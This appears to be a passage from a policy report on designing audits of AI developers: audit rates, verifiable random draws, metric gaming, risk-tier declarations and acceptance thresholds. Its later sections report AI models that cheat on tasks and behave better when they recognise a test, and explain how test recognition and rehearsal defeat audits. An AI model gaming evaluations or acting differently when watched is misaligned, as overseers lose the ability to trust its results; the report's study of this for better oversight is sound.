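If the auditor instead announces the number of tests first, it can allow for the company's reaction. This always leaves the auditor better off by its own measure, which combines its income from fines, costs and concern for compliance. But people's data may be less well protected. An auditor that cares mainly about its finances announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret. The company then unlearns less thoroughly, and the auditor collects more in fines and spends less on tests. If the auditor cares enough about compliance, it announces more tests than it would have run in secret, and the company unlearns more thoroughly.

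Announcing the rate therefore helps the public only if the overseer wants what the public wants. That is another reason for a legislature to set the rate itself, or to keep fines out of the overseer's budget.

In simulations based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, announcing the number of tests raised the company's payoff by up to 41% and the auditor's by up to 563%. The 563% figure means little because the auditor's payoff adds fines and subtracts costs, so it can be close to zero. Lin and colleagues conclude that regulators should reconsider their reliance on undisclosed and unannounced audits. Their result supports disclosing how much the auditor will test, but it is not evidence against unannounced visits, because the auditor in their game never reveals which tests it will run or when.

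### The draw

Burnat and Davidson simulate a company that reports a score in each of twelve rounds, and show what happens when the company learns which rounds the auditor will check. They test five ways of gaming the reports against five audit policies. The company can report figures that are two rounds old, add five percentage points every time, pick the most flattering of five estimates, shrink the sample behind the report, or add five points only in rounds it knows the auditor will skip. The auditor can check a single round, every third round, or four rounds picked at random. It can also check every third round and require a minimum sample, or start with two checks and switch to checking every round once it sees a suspicious gap.

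They ran the policy with four random rounds 60 times, 30 with the dates disclosed and 30 with them private. They tried two substitutes for the strategy that depends on knowing the dates, since a company can't use it when the dates are private.

| What the company knows | What it does | Runs in which the auditor caught it | Average rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four dates | Reports honestly on those dates and adds five points in the other eight rounds | 0 of 30 | Never detected |
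| Only that there will be four audits | Adds five points in every round | 30 of 30 | 1.3 |
| Only that there will be four audits | Guesses four dates, reports honestly on those and adds five points in the rest | 30 of 30 | 2.1 |

The odds explain the perfect record. The guesser escapes only if it picks exactly the right four rounds out of twelve, and there are 495 ways to pick four. But both substitutes misreport in at least eight rounds, which makes them easier to catch than a company that misreports less often. A company that misreported in one round would have a one-in-three chance of being audited in that round, and one that misreported in two would have a 58% chance of being audited in at least one of them. Keeping the draw private preserves the overseer's odds of detection, but those odds still depend on how many rounds it audits.

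Detection also didn't reduce the misreporting. The company that added five points every time misreported as much in the eight unaudited rounds as the company that knew the audit dates, because the simulation has no consequences for a company that gets caught. Burnat and Davidson don't model profits or penalties or solve for an equilibrium, so their results show which strategies a given policy catches, but not which strategy a company would choose.

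The policy that starts with two checks depends on keeping their randomly drawn dates secret. Against a company that always adds five points, it halves the misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with a fixed schedule of checking every third round, because the first check exposes the added points and the auditor then checks every round. But if the company knows the two dates, it reports honestly on both and the auditor never becomes suspicious. The company can then misreport in ten rounds, compared with eight under the fixed schedule. An overseer can safely publish that it will audit more after a suspicious result, but not the dates of the initial checks.

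### A draw that anyone can check

If the draw is secret, the public has to trust whoever makes it. An overseer could spare a favoured developer and blame chance, or quietly skip audits to save money. The overseer in Wagner and Knoepfle's model prefers fixed dates because of the temptation to skip audits.

Cryptography can keep randomly drawn audit dates secret beforehand and make the draw checkable afterwards. The simplest method is a sealed seed. In January, the overseer picks a long random number, the seed, and publishes its hash. A public formula turns the seed into the year's audit dates. In December, the overseer publishes the seed, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash, run the formula, and compare the dates with those of the actual audits. *vVote* (2014), which describes an electronic voting system for the Australian state of Victoria, uses a similar idea to check ballots.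 The random numbers behind each ballot stay sealed unless the ballot is randomly chosen for audit. The printer then reveals them, and anyone can check that it constructed the ballot correctly.

A dishonest overseer could still try thousands of seeds in private and seal the one whose dates suit it. To prevent this, the formula can combine the seed with a number that nobody controls and that doesn't exist until the hash is public. This number can come from a randomness beacon, a network of computers run by separate organisations that jointly publishes a new random value every few seconds. The overseer then can't choose the dates, and the developer can't work them out without the seed. But someone at the overseer can look up every date for the rest of the year, and could leak them.

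An overseer that uses the beacon without a seed has nothing to leak, because nobody, including the overseer, knows the results in advance. But it has to time its draws carefully. If it draws on the first of each month, a developer that isn't picked knows it is safe until the next draw. Drawing daily, with a chance of about 0.29% each day, shortens that safe period to a day and still gives a developer a one-in-twelve chance of being picked each month. For anything that leaves a record, the overseer can instead draw after the month is over and the developer has published hashes of its logs. The draw then determines whether the auditor will open the logs.

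*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a system that chooses which records an auditor sees after the developer has submitted hashes of them all. The developer hashes each record together with a secret random value, so that nobody can guess the contents. It signs the list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which log when it arrived. A beacon value that appears a few seconds later determines which records the developer must reveal. The servers return signed receipts, so anyone can later check that the developer revealed the right records. A developer that can't produce a selected record fails the audit.

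The draw is fair as long as any colluding operators are too few to control the beacon and at least one of the servers the auditor relies on is honest. Committing to 100,000 records took only a fifth of a second, and checking a receipt took at most about a quarter of a second.

A developer could try to cheat by registering the same records five times in different orders and showing the auditor only the draw it liked best. If ten of 1,000 records are false and each draw selects 100, a single draw misses all ten 35% of the time. With five draws, at least one misses them all 88% of the time. NoCherry prevents this by having the auditor fix a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one list under that name.

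A developer that disliked its draw might still claim that a server had failed and ask to start again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor query the servers directly for what the developer registered. If a list exists under the old name, the audit has to use it. This rule is strict enough that a real fault at one server can make an honest developer fail.

The system proves that the draw from the list was fair, but not that the list was complete, so the auditor still needs an independent way to find out which records should exist.

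Checkable draws also restrain the overseer, because at the end of the year anyone can compute which audits the lottery required and see which never happened. This is a practical version of von Stengel's roulette wheel. Navaie suggests something similar for safety research. Journals and funders would promise in advance that independent teams will verify a fixed share of the most important safety claims. A lottery would choose the claims, so that a laboratory couldn't avoid the checks by understating the importance of its strongest claims. The journals and funders would also publish the overall results of random spot checks on other work.

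### How much evidence a report needs

Burnat and Davidson's formula for the margin of error shows why a company that shrinks its sample can escape even if the auditor checks every round. The margin is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the reported score and n is the number of cases behind it. With a score of 0.5, it is 0.031 for 1,000 cases and 0.098 for 100, so only the smaller sample hides a false addition of 0.05. None of the three policies with ordinary schedules ever caught this strategy.

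As a remedy, they test a minimum sample size. The auditor flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases, whatever its score. This rule caught the company at its first audit, but it also flags honest reports about small groups. For example, a developer can't supply 500 cases if it is reporting how safely its model answers questions in a language that only 200 customers use. An overseer should therefore treat a small sample as a reason to ask for an explanation or more evidence, not as a violation.

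A company that knows the minimum will supply exactly 500 cases and can then exaggerate by up to 4.4 points without triggering the test. Keeping the minimum secret would be a poor solution, because honest companies would fail for breaking a rule they couldn't have known about. Raising the minimum helps only slowly, since halving the 4.4-point margin takes four times as many cases.

Under the simulated rule, uncertainty helps the company because the auditor accepts any report that it can't show to be wrong. The overseer could instead have the auditor subtract the margin from the reported score and credit the company only with what remains. A report of 55% would then count as about 52% if it were based on 1,000 cases and about 45% if it were based on 100. Shrinking the sample would lower the company's credited score by seven points, so the overseer could publish the whole formula safely. Honest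 reports on small groups would lose points too, but they could still pass if the scores were high enough.

### The metric and the pass mark

Publishing a detailed definition of a metric can prevent some gaming. One of Burnat and Davidson's simulated companies exploits a vague definition by calculating its score in five defensible ways, for example by counting different groups of users, and reporting the highest. This exaggerates the score by 4.5 points on average. A definition that leaves only one way to calculate the score would stop this.

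But a precise metric is also easier to game. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study a social media platform that has to limit how much harmful content it recommends to a protected group, such as children. A classifier scores each post from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. The platform passes if the average score of its recommendations is at most 0.20. It can show the same harmful post with a different caption, thumbnail or wording, and the classifier wrongly gives some versions low scores.

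In their worked example, the platform has four harmless posts and three harmful ones, and each harmful post comes in an original and a disguised version. The originals score between 0.85 and 0.95, but the disguised versions score only 0.10 to 0.15. The platform can therefore recommend nothing but disguised harmful posts and pass easily. Since a harmful post may score as little as 0.10, the score guarantees only that the harmful share of recommendations is no more than

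0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2.0

That is 200% of everything the platform recommends, so the guarantee is worthless.

The repair is to put all versions of a post in one class and give each of them the score of the worst version in the class. Every harmful post then scores at least 0.85, in whatever version the platform shows it. If a share H of the recommendations is harmful, the average score is at least 0.85 × H, and a platform that passes must have

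H ≤ 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 0.235

Under the repaired metric, at most 23.5% of the platform's recommendations can be harmful, whatever strategy it follows. In the worked example, Burnat and Davidson let the platform choose the recommendations that benefited it most. All of them were harmful under the original metric, compared with 7.4% under the repaired one, and the platform's benefit fell by about 18%. Scoring each version by the average of its class would also stop the platform from gaining by switching versions, but it would only guarantee that at most 42% of recommendations are harmful.

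The overseer can publish everything about this metric, including the classes, because the guarantee already assumes that the platform knows them. But certain errors in the classes would break it. If the auditor labels one harmful version as harmless, the platform can recommend only that version. High average agreement among the people who label the posts is therefore little protection, and the overseer has to check each version. The guarantee also fails if the classifier misses every version of some harmful post. If the worst version scores only 0.05, the limit rises to 400%. Burnat and Davidson would report such a class separately as uncertified until the classifier improves. They tested the method only on invented catalogues of posts, and it doesn't cover disguises that the published classes leave out.

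An overseer could adapt the idea to tests of AI models. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example consist of 100 dangerous requests in ten wordings each, and the model answers 50 questions unsafely, so it scores 95% and passes. If all 50 failures belong to five requests, the model handles the other 95 requests safely in every wording. If they are spread across 50 requests, anyone who tries all ten wordings can get unsafe answers to half the requests. Scoring each request by its worst answer gives 95% in the first case and 50% in the second, which is closer to what a determined user would experience.

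The pass mark would have to change as well. A model that gives unsafe answers at random to 1% of questions would score 99% under the old method. Under the new one, it would fail at least one of ten wordings for nearly 10% of requests, so it would score about 90% and fall below a pass mark of 95%. Whether it should fail depends on how much harm one unsafe answer could do.

The overseer can publish the metric and the pass mark, but it should keep the exact questions private. A developer might train its model on published questions, even by accident, because they could end up in the text it collects for training. Karamuk and colleagues point out that even rephrased versions of test questions can contaminate training data and slip past filters. But if all the questions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the test is any good. NoCherry offers a compromise. An overseer with 10,000 private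 questions could commit to all of them, reveal a random 200 for public criticism, and never use those 200 again.

### When the model recognises the test

Even if a developer knows neither the date nor the questions of an audit, the model may still detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen used much simpler software to make diesel cars detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain the problem.

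They also use a simple calculation to show why a test can look more convincing than it is. In their example, a company thinks a coding model is equally likely to be safe or misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A misaligned model would insert a security flaw in 1% of tasks. If a misaligned model behaves the same way in tests as in use, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through 1,000 tests without inserting a flaw, so passing is strong evidence that the model is safe.

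A misaligned model that recognises every test can behave well in all of them and is certain to pass. A pass therefore leaves the chance that the company's model is misaligned at 50%. If a misaligned model recognises 99% of the tests, only ten of the 1,000 can expose it, and a pass reduces that chance from 50% to just 47%. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, because the model would recognise 99 out of every 100.

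Monitoring a model in use could partly make up for an uninformative test, but monitoring is becoming harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems before their release. Based on these tests, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A model that suspects a test may behave differently, and there is limited evidence that recent models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment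 took a couple of days, and peralice describes the results as very tentative.

Anthropic's investigations found that Fable 5.2 and another new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, were more aware of their situation than its other recent models. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an overseer can't tell whether the model's real behaviour is slightly or much worse than its test results.

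An overseer could require developers to run the same tasks with and without a line that mentions a test, and to publish the difference in results. A large difference would show that the test results are unreliable. A small one could mean that the model behaves consistently, or that it treated both versions as tests. The comparison is therefore informative only if the version without the line looks like ordinary use.

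Publishing full transcripts after an audit would let outsiders check the auditor's conclusions, but developers train later models on public text, and those models could learn from the transcripts what an audit looks like. It would be safer for the overseer to publish the results and a general description of the method, and let vetted reviewers examine the transcripts in private.

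## Which developers and which claims to audit

So far, this report has assumed that the overseer audits every release at the same rate. Suppose instead that each developer must declare before a release whether its model belongs in a low-risk tier, which has light rules, or a high-risk tier, which has strict ones. The overseer can audit the two tiers at different rates, but developers know the rates and choose their declarations accordingly. If the overseer audits only models declared high-risk, few developers will admit that their model is high-risk.

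### Auditing every report in a range

Economists first studied this problem in loans and insurance. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an investor who funds a project but can't see its result without paying to verify it. Economists call this costly state verification. Without verification, the entrepreneur, who can see the result, would always report a bad one and keep the profit.

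In Townsend's solution, the entrepreneur owes the investor a fixed sum. If the entrepreneur reports that the project did too badly to pay it, the investor always verifies the report and accepts less. Verification would expose a false report of failure, and an entrepreneur whose project did well has no reason to lie about how well, because the sum owed stays the same. This resembles ordinary debt, where a company pays a fixed amount unless it goes bankrupt, and bankruptcy leads to an expensive examination of its accounts.

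For AI, the equivalent rule would be to audit every release that a developer declares low-risk. This would expose every false declaration that an audit can detect, but the overseer would also pay to audit every honest one. Townsend shows that deterrence requires less than this. If verification is certain and a liar loses everything when verified, lying leaves an entrepreneur strictly worse off than honesty, so the investor can verify a little less often and still deter lying.

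### Why random audits do better

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out how a tax collector should use random audits. In its example, half of the taxpayers have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3. An audit costs 1 and always reveals the taxpayer's true wealth. The collector can't take more than a person has, so the worst penalty for lying is losing everything.

| Rule | Share of people audited | Revenue per person, after audit costs |
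|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays 1, with no audits | 0% | 1.0 |
| Everyone pays 2 if they have it; audit every claim to have only 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Everyone pays all they have; audit every claim to have 1 or 2 | 75% | 1.0 |
| Audit 60% of claims to have 1, 20% of claims to have 2, and no claims to have 3 | 35% | 1.1 |

Under the random rule, a person with 3 who tells the truth pays 2.2 and keeps 0.8. If they claim to have 2, they pay 2 and keep 1 if they aren't audited, or nothing if they are. The chance of escaping an audit is 80%, so this lie is also worth 0.8 on average. If they claim to have 1, they have a 40% chance of keeping 2, which is again worth 0.8. No lie is better than the truth, and the collector hasn't wasted any audits on making one lie less attractive than another.

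The audit rate falls as the claimed wealth rises because liars want to look poor. The collector never audits a claim to have 3, since nobody gains by making it falsely. An overseer of AI developers should likewise concentrate on declarations of low risk, because those are the ones a dishonest developer would want to make. This holds even though the models that honest developers put in the high-risk tier are more dangerous. The overseer may still need to test those models for other reasons, but not to check whether they belong in that tier.

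Border and Sobel also find that an honest person should never be worse off after an audit. In the example, a person with 2 pays all of it up front and gets it all back if an audit confirms the claim. The high initial payment makes the same claim less attractive to a richer liar, and the refund keeps down the average tax on honest people. Refunds remain useful when taxpayers dislike risk, a case the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied. For AI developers, the reward for a clean audit might be a faster decision on the next release.

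The collector has to keep its promise to refund the money. Border and Sobel prove that if taxpayers expect it to take everything after an audit, regardless of the result, random audits bring in no more than the best rule under which it audits all reports of some kinds and none of the others.

### A separate audit rate for each declaration

Border and Sobel assume that people tell the truth when they would do equally well by lying. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume the opposite. In their model, the overseer commits to an audit vector, a list with one audit rate for each possible report. Everyone then picks a best response. If several outcomes are stable, the overseer gets the worst one for it, so a plan that does well in this model doesn't rely on anyone's goodwill.

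The paper's main application is benefit fraud, but its two-type example can also describe risk tiers. In this version, half of the developers have high-risk models. Declaring high risk is worth 1 to a developer, and declaring low risk is worth 2 because the rules are lighter. An audit costs the overseer 1 and always exposes a false declaration. The penalty is 4 for falsely declaring low risk and 3 for falsely declaring high risk, which no developer would want to do. If the overseer audits a share p of low-risk declarations, a false one is worth 2 − 4p on average. An honest declaration of high risk is worth 1, so a developer with a high-risk model does better by being honest once p exceeds a quarter.

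| Audit rate for low-risk declarations | What developers with high-risk models do | Overseer's payoff per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lie | 0 |
| 20% | Lie | 0.20 |
| 25% | Either; in the worst case, all lie | 0.25 |
| 26% | Tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 50% | Tell the truth | 1.75 |
| 100% | Tell the truth | 1.50 |

The payoff is what correct treatment of the models is worth to the overseer, minus the payments and audit costs, plus any penalties. It jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.875 just above the 25% threshold. No rate above 25% is strictly best, because the overseer could always save a little by lowering it slightly while staying above the threshold. In practice, the overseer should leave a margin above 25%, as it would with a single rate for all releases.

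Keeping developers honest is not always worth the auditing it requires. If more than 94% of developers in this example truly had low-risk models, the overseer would do best to audit nobody and accept the few false declarations. That is reasonable for small benefit claims, but this threshold depends on how much harm a false declaration does. In the example, a falsely declared model is worth nothing to the overseer. If each one instead did harm of 100, the overseer should stop auditing only if more than 99.8% of developers had low-risk models.

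### Making every lie equally unattractive

With more than two tiers, the overseer has to consider which lie a developer would choose. In Das and colleagues' model, the penalty depends only on the false report, so a particular lie is worth the same to everyone who tells it, and the same lie is best for all potential liars. A developer tells that lie if it is worth more to them than an honest report. This divides the tiers at a single threshold, with liars below it and honest developers above.

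If the overseer wants no lie to be worth more than u, the audit rate for report k has to be at least

(payment for k − u) ÷ penalty for k

In one set of the paper's simulations, three reports are worth 1, 2 and 3 to a developer, and the penalties for making them falsely are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Developers of the lowest type get 1 by reporting honestly, so to keep everyone honest, a false report can't be worth more than 1 on average. The overseer therefore needs to audit just over 1/3.5, or about 29%, of the middle reports and just over 2/4.5, or about 44%, of the top ones. If it audits only 20% of the middle reports, a false one is worth 1.3 on average, and every developer of the lowest type will report falsely, no matter how many top reports the overseer audits.

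The overseer doesn't need many tiers. Das and colleagues divided the same simulated population into different numbers of tiers, from 2 to 200. The results improved quickly as the number of tiers increased, then hardly changed once the division was moderately fine.

The same reasoning applies to the separate claims in one report. Suppose a developer makes three claims about a release and would gain 20, 12 and 5 by falsifying them. As in the running example, each audit of a false claim gives the developer an expected loss of 80. The deterrence condition requires audit rates of 25%, 15% and 6.25%. The overseer could decide separately whether to audit each claim, and would check about 0.46 claims per release on average.

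If the overseer's audit probabilities can add up to only 0.25, one option is what Das and colleagues call water-filling, which reduces the gain from the most profitable lie until it equals the gain from the next, then reduces both together. Here that means auditing the first claim 17.5% of the time and the second 7.5%, so that no lie gains the developer more than 6. But all three lies are still profitable, so a developer that lies whenever it is profitable will tell all of them. To deter such a developer, the overseer should instead use all its audits to fully deter some of the lies, either the first one or the other two. Water-filling makes more sense if developers are somewhat reluctant to lie, for example because they fear for their reputation, and a gain of 6 isn't enough to overcome that reluctance.

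### Reacting to the pattern of reports

An overseer might wait to see all the declarations before setting its audit rates, and audit more if suspiciously many developers declare low risk. It would then be responding to developers as a group, rather than stepping up audits of one developer after a suspicious report. Das and colleagues prove that the overseer gains nothing from this approach in their main model.

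This is because their model has a huge number of tiny participants, so a single developer can't noticeably change the pattern of reports and takes the audit rates as given. Developers respond to whatever rates the overseer's reaction leads to just as they would if the overseer had announced those rates at the start. A threat to react could rule out the bad outcomes, but a fixed rate slightly above the threshold already does.

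The result also requires that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms, that audits make no mistakes, that the overseer knows how common each type of developer is, and that it can buy as many audits as it wants. If the overseer has a fixed number of auditors, the audit rate falls whenever more developers make the declaration it is auditing. *Tax Riots* (Bassetto and Phelan, 2006) shows how this can cause compliance to collapse. In its model, a tax system that works well if people are honest also has a second stable outcome, in which everyone under-reports because they expect everyone else to.

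The two-type example has the same weakness. Suppose there are 100 developers, 50 of them with high-risk models.

| Audits available | If all are honest (50 low-risk declarations) | If all declare low risk (100 declarations) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26% audited, so lying doesn't pay | 13% audited, so lying pays |
| 26 | Up to 52% audited, so lying doesn't pay | 26% audited, so lying doesn't pay |

Thirteen audits are enough to keep developers honest, but only if they expect one another to be honest. To rule out mass lying, the overseer needs capacity for twice as many audits, although it will normally use only half of that capacity. Das and colleagues reach the same limit when they give the overseer a fixed budget. In this example, if the overseer can't audit more than a quarter of all developers, no reactive rule can prevent an outcome in which everyone declares low risk.

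### When there are only a few developers

Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so one company's declaration changes the pattern of declarations. Suppose the overseer knows that three of six developers have high-risk models. It announces that it will audit nobody if it receives three low-risk declarations, and will audit every low-risk declaration if it receives more. With payments and penalties as before, a false declaration is worth 2 − 4 = −2, so nobody lies. The overseer pays for no audits, whereas it would still have to pay for some under a fixed audit rate.

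The threat works only because the overseer knows how many models are high-risk. If there might be two or four, a fourth low-risk declaration doesn't prove that anyone lied. Das and colleagues leave both small groups and imperfect audits to future research, so their results can guide which declarations to audit more, but they don't give exact audit rates for six companies.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies small groups of companies. In the model, an authority allocates something every company wants more of, such as pollution permits, and only the company knows how much it needs. The authority can audit a fixed number of companies, and the audits are perfectly accurate. For AI, the authority might allocate permission to use computing power.

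In the best scheme, a company that asks for less than a cutoff gets a basic allowance and no audit. Companies that ask for more enter a pool for random audits, with a higher chance of an audit for larger requests. An audited company gets what it asked for if it told the truth and nothing if it lied. A company in the pool that isn't audited gets less than it asked for. As in Border and Sobel's scheme, an honest company is better off with an audit than without one.

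The reduced allowances deter exaggeration, so the authority needs fewer audits. Together, the audit rates and reductions make every lie equally attractive, which also avoids wasting audits. However, some honest companies get less than they need just because they weren't picked in the lottery. As the number of companies grows, the problem becomes the familiar one where the authority pays for each audit.

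### Targeting developers by their record

Another way to stretch an audit budget is to choose which developers to audit based on what earlier audits found. In 1984, the economist Joseph Greenberg proposed a scheme like this that sorted taxpayers into three groups. In 1988, Winston Harrington used a similar scheme with two groups to explain why companies often obey pollution rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small.

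Suppose the overseer in the running example can audit only 10% of releases. A developer that skimps gains 20 and expects a penalty of 8, so auditing everyone at the same rate deters nobody. The overseer could instead sort developers like this:

| Group | Audit rate | After an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 10% | Exposed violators go on probation |
| Probation | 10% | Developers that pass return to the first group; exposed violators move to permanent auditing |
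| Permanent auditing | 100% | No change |

A developer with a clean record still skimps, because it gains 12 on average each time. On probation, skimping would gain it the same 12, but would turn an 8% chance of regaining its clean record into an 8% chance of permanent auditing. So it complies on probation if a clean record is worth at least 12 ÷ 0.08 = 150. A clean record is worth that much if the developer values each release at least about 95% as much as the one before.

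In the long run, about 44% of releases come from developers on probation, which comply. The permanent group stays empty, so the threat that makes probation work uses no audits. But an overseer without records could do nearly as well by auditing 40% of developers at a rate of just over 25%, which would make them comply, and ignoring the rest. Records help more if probation lasts longer. If only half of clean audits end probation, compliance rises to 62%, although developers then have to value each release about 97% as much as the one before.

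AI developers may not be that patient, especially in a race. Carrying out the threat also takes a large share of the audit budget when there are few developers. If six developers each make eight releases a year, auditing 10% of the 48 releases takes about five audits, while auditing every release from just one developer takes eight. Developers that know the budget might not believe the threat.

Two mistaken findings could also put an honest developer under permanent auditing. Letting developers out after some years would be fairer but would weaken the threat. A record includes only the violations that auditors have noticed, so careless developers go on probation while those that hide their violations well do not. A developer could also escape a bad record by releasing its next model through a new subsidiary, unless the overseer attaches the record to everyone who controls the company.

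An overseer can also use a developer's history of reports, even if it has never caught anyone. *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2012) models taxpayers who start with low incomes and at some point move permanently to high ones, which they can hide. In this model, the best audit plan runs in cycles. At the start of each cycle, the tax authority doesn't audit a taxpayer who reports a low income, but if the low reports continue past a certain time, it begins to audit with some probability.

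If a developer's models will eventually cross a threshold of dangerous capability, its first declaration that they are still below the threshold is quite believable. The tenth deserves more suspicion, especially if the developer's competitors crossed the threshold long ago.

### Using a lottery instead of an audit

In some cases, the overseer could get honest reports without inspecting anything. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives an example in which an auditor scores a bank from 0 to 1 and wants to give a high score only if the bank has high standards. The bank always wants a high score, but it dislikes risk. If there is a 40% chance that its standards are high, the auditor's best plan is to give a bank that claims high standards a score of 1 with probability one-third and a 0 otherwise, and to give a bank that admits to low standards a certain score of 1/9. Claiming high standards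 brings a higher average score, but the added risk makes the two options equally attractive to a bank with low standards. It has no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth, and Iakovlev proves that if the auditor is fully bound to such a plan, its worst outcome is no better than if it had no report at all. The auditor can fix this by leaving a small share of decisions to someone who can respond freely to what the bank says. Even then, an overseer of AI developers would have to refuse some safe models by chance, and a developer willing to risk everything to win a race may not dislike risk enough for the lottery to work.

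## When to accept a developer's safety evidence

Random audits are mainly a tool for detection. When an auditor is instead deciding whether to accept a developer's safety evidence, a developer with an unsafe system gains nothing by keeping quiet, so it needs another strategy.

| | Detection | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove something | The overseer must prove a violation | The developer must prove that the system meets the requirement |
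| What silence means | The release goes ahead | The release stays blocked |
| The error that costs most | A missed violation | A false acceptance |
| What a developer with an unsafe system does | Hides the fault and hopes that no auditor finds it | Applies anyway and hopes for a lucky pass, or shows only its best results |

Any test will pass some unsafe systems by luck. The number an overseer can tolerate depends partly on what a developer with an unsafe system stands to gain by taking the test.

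### The price of a lucky pass

Suppose that applying for approval costs a developer C, mostly for testing, and that approval is worth R. A developer that knows its system is unsafe still passes with probability α, the test's false-acceptance rate. It expects to gain α × R and pays C whatever the result, so it has no reason to apply if

α ≤ C ÷ R

If an application costs $5 million (C) and approval brings in $500 million (R), the test can pass at most 1% of unsafe systems. If it passed 5%, a developer with an unsafe system would spend $5 million to apply and expect to bring in $25 million on average.

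Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, uses this limit to explain why regulators demand strong evidence. If a regulator accepted any new treatment that did better than the old one in a trial, even by a small margin, it would accept a treatment with no effect half of the time, and anyone can think of thousands of useless treatments. Tetenov shows that a regulator who knows nothing about the quality of the applicants gets the best worst-case result by setting the false-acceptance rate at C/R. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the limit at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the final stage of testing before a new drug's approval.

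The same test can work well when the reward for passing is small and badly when it is large. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical $10 million drug trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't apply, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same maker expects to gain $40 million and applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless. Lowering the share of useless drugs that pass to 0.5% would make those applications unprofitable again.

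Approval of a frontier AI system could be worth far more than the cost of testing it. The lightest of Brundage and colleagues' audits costs roughly $500,000. If an application costs only that much and approval is worth $5 billion, the limit on an unsafe system's chance of passing is 0.01%. To confirm this accuracy directly, the overseer would have to test about 30,000 systems it knew to be unsafe and see none pass.

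The overseer can loosen the limit by fining developers that fail the test. With a fine of F, the limit becomes (C + F) ÷ (R + F). In the first example, a fine of 100 raises it from 1% to 17.5%. But safe systems sometimes fail too. If a small company's safe system has an 80% chance of passing, and approval is worth 20 to the company, it would expect to make 11 without the fine and lose 9 with it.

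A test can also be so strict that nobody applies. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which the entry fee is 15% of the prize, so developers enter only if their chance of passing is high enough to justify the fee. Non-compliant developers all enter once the false-acceptance rate exceeds 15%. If the test is very strict, they stay away, but so do compliant developers, because they too pass less than 15% of the time.

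The C/R limit deters only developers that know their systems are unsafe. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe will apply anyway, and the test is the only protection. If accepting an unsafe system could be catastrophic, the overseer therefore needs a false acceptance rate well below C/R. The overseer should also count towards C only what a developer with an unsafe system spends because it is applying, since testing that the developer does for its own purposes doesn't make applying less attractive.

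### Retries, rehearsals and selected results

The limit assumes that each payment of C buys one chance of passing. Suppose instead that the first application costs 5, because the developer must set up the tests, but a repeat costs only 0.1. Each repeat gives an unsafe developer a 1% chance of gaining 500, worth 5 on average, so it keeps applying until it passes. Its chance of passing at least once is about 10% after ten attempts and 40% after 50. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can also train many bad models and submit them all, knowing what share will pass.

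A fee that raises the cost of each attempt to 5 would remove the profit. The overseer could instead make each retry harder to pass, with false-acceptance rates of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, which total at most 1%. That would also make it harder for a developer that has really fixed the fault to pass, so the fee is usually better. Either way, the overseer has to count attempts by subsidiaries and treat a slightly altered model as a retry.

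Selective reporting does even more damage. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent evaluations, and the overseer requires three passes. If the overseer chooses the three evaluations, the system has a 0.8% chance of passing them all, which is within the limit. If the developer can run all ten and submit its best three, the chance of success rises to 32%. An application that costs 5 then has an expected payoff of about 161.

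Registration is the usual remedy for selective reporting. The developer lists its tests before running them and reports every result, and any missing result counts as a failure. But a developer could still run ten tests in private first and register only the three that its model passed. If the official tests use the same questions, the model will probably pass them again.

The C/R limit already allows for developers that know more about their systems than the overseer does. The limit fails only when rehearsal reveals the result of the test itself. Suppose a developer makes many small variants of an unsafe model, each with a 1% chance of passing a fixed test, and rehearsing costs 0.02 per variant. The developer finds a variant that passes after 100 rehearsals on average, at an average total cost of 2. It then pays 5 to apply and is certain to win 500.

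If the overseer runs the test itself with new questions, a variant that passed the rehearsal because it happened to suit the old questions loses its advantage, but a variant that is good at recognising tests does not.

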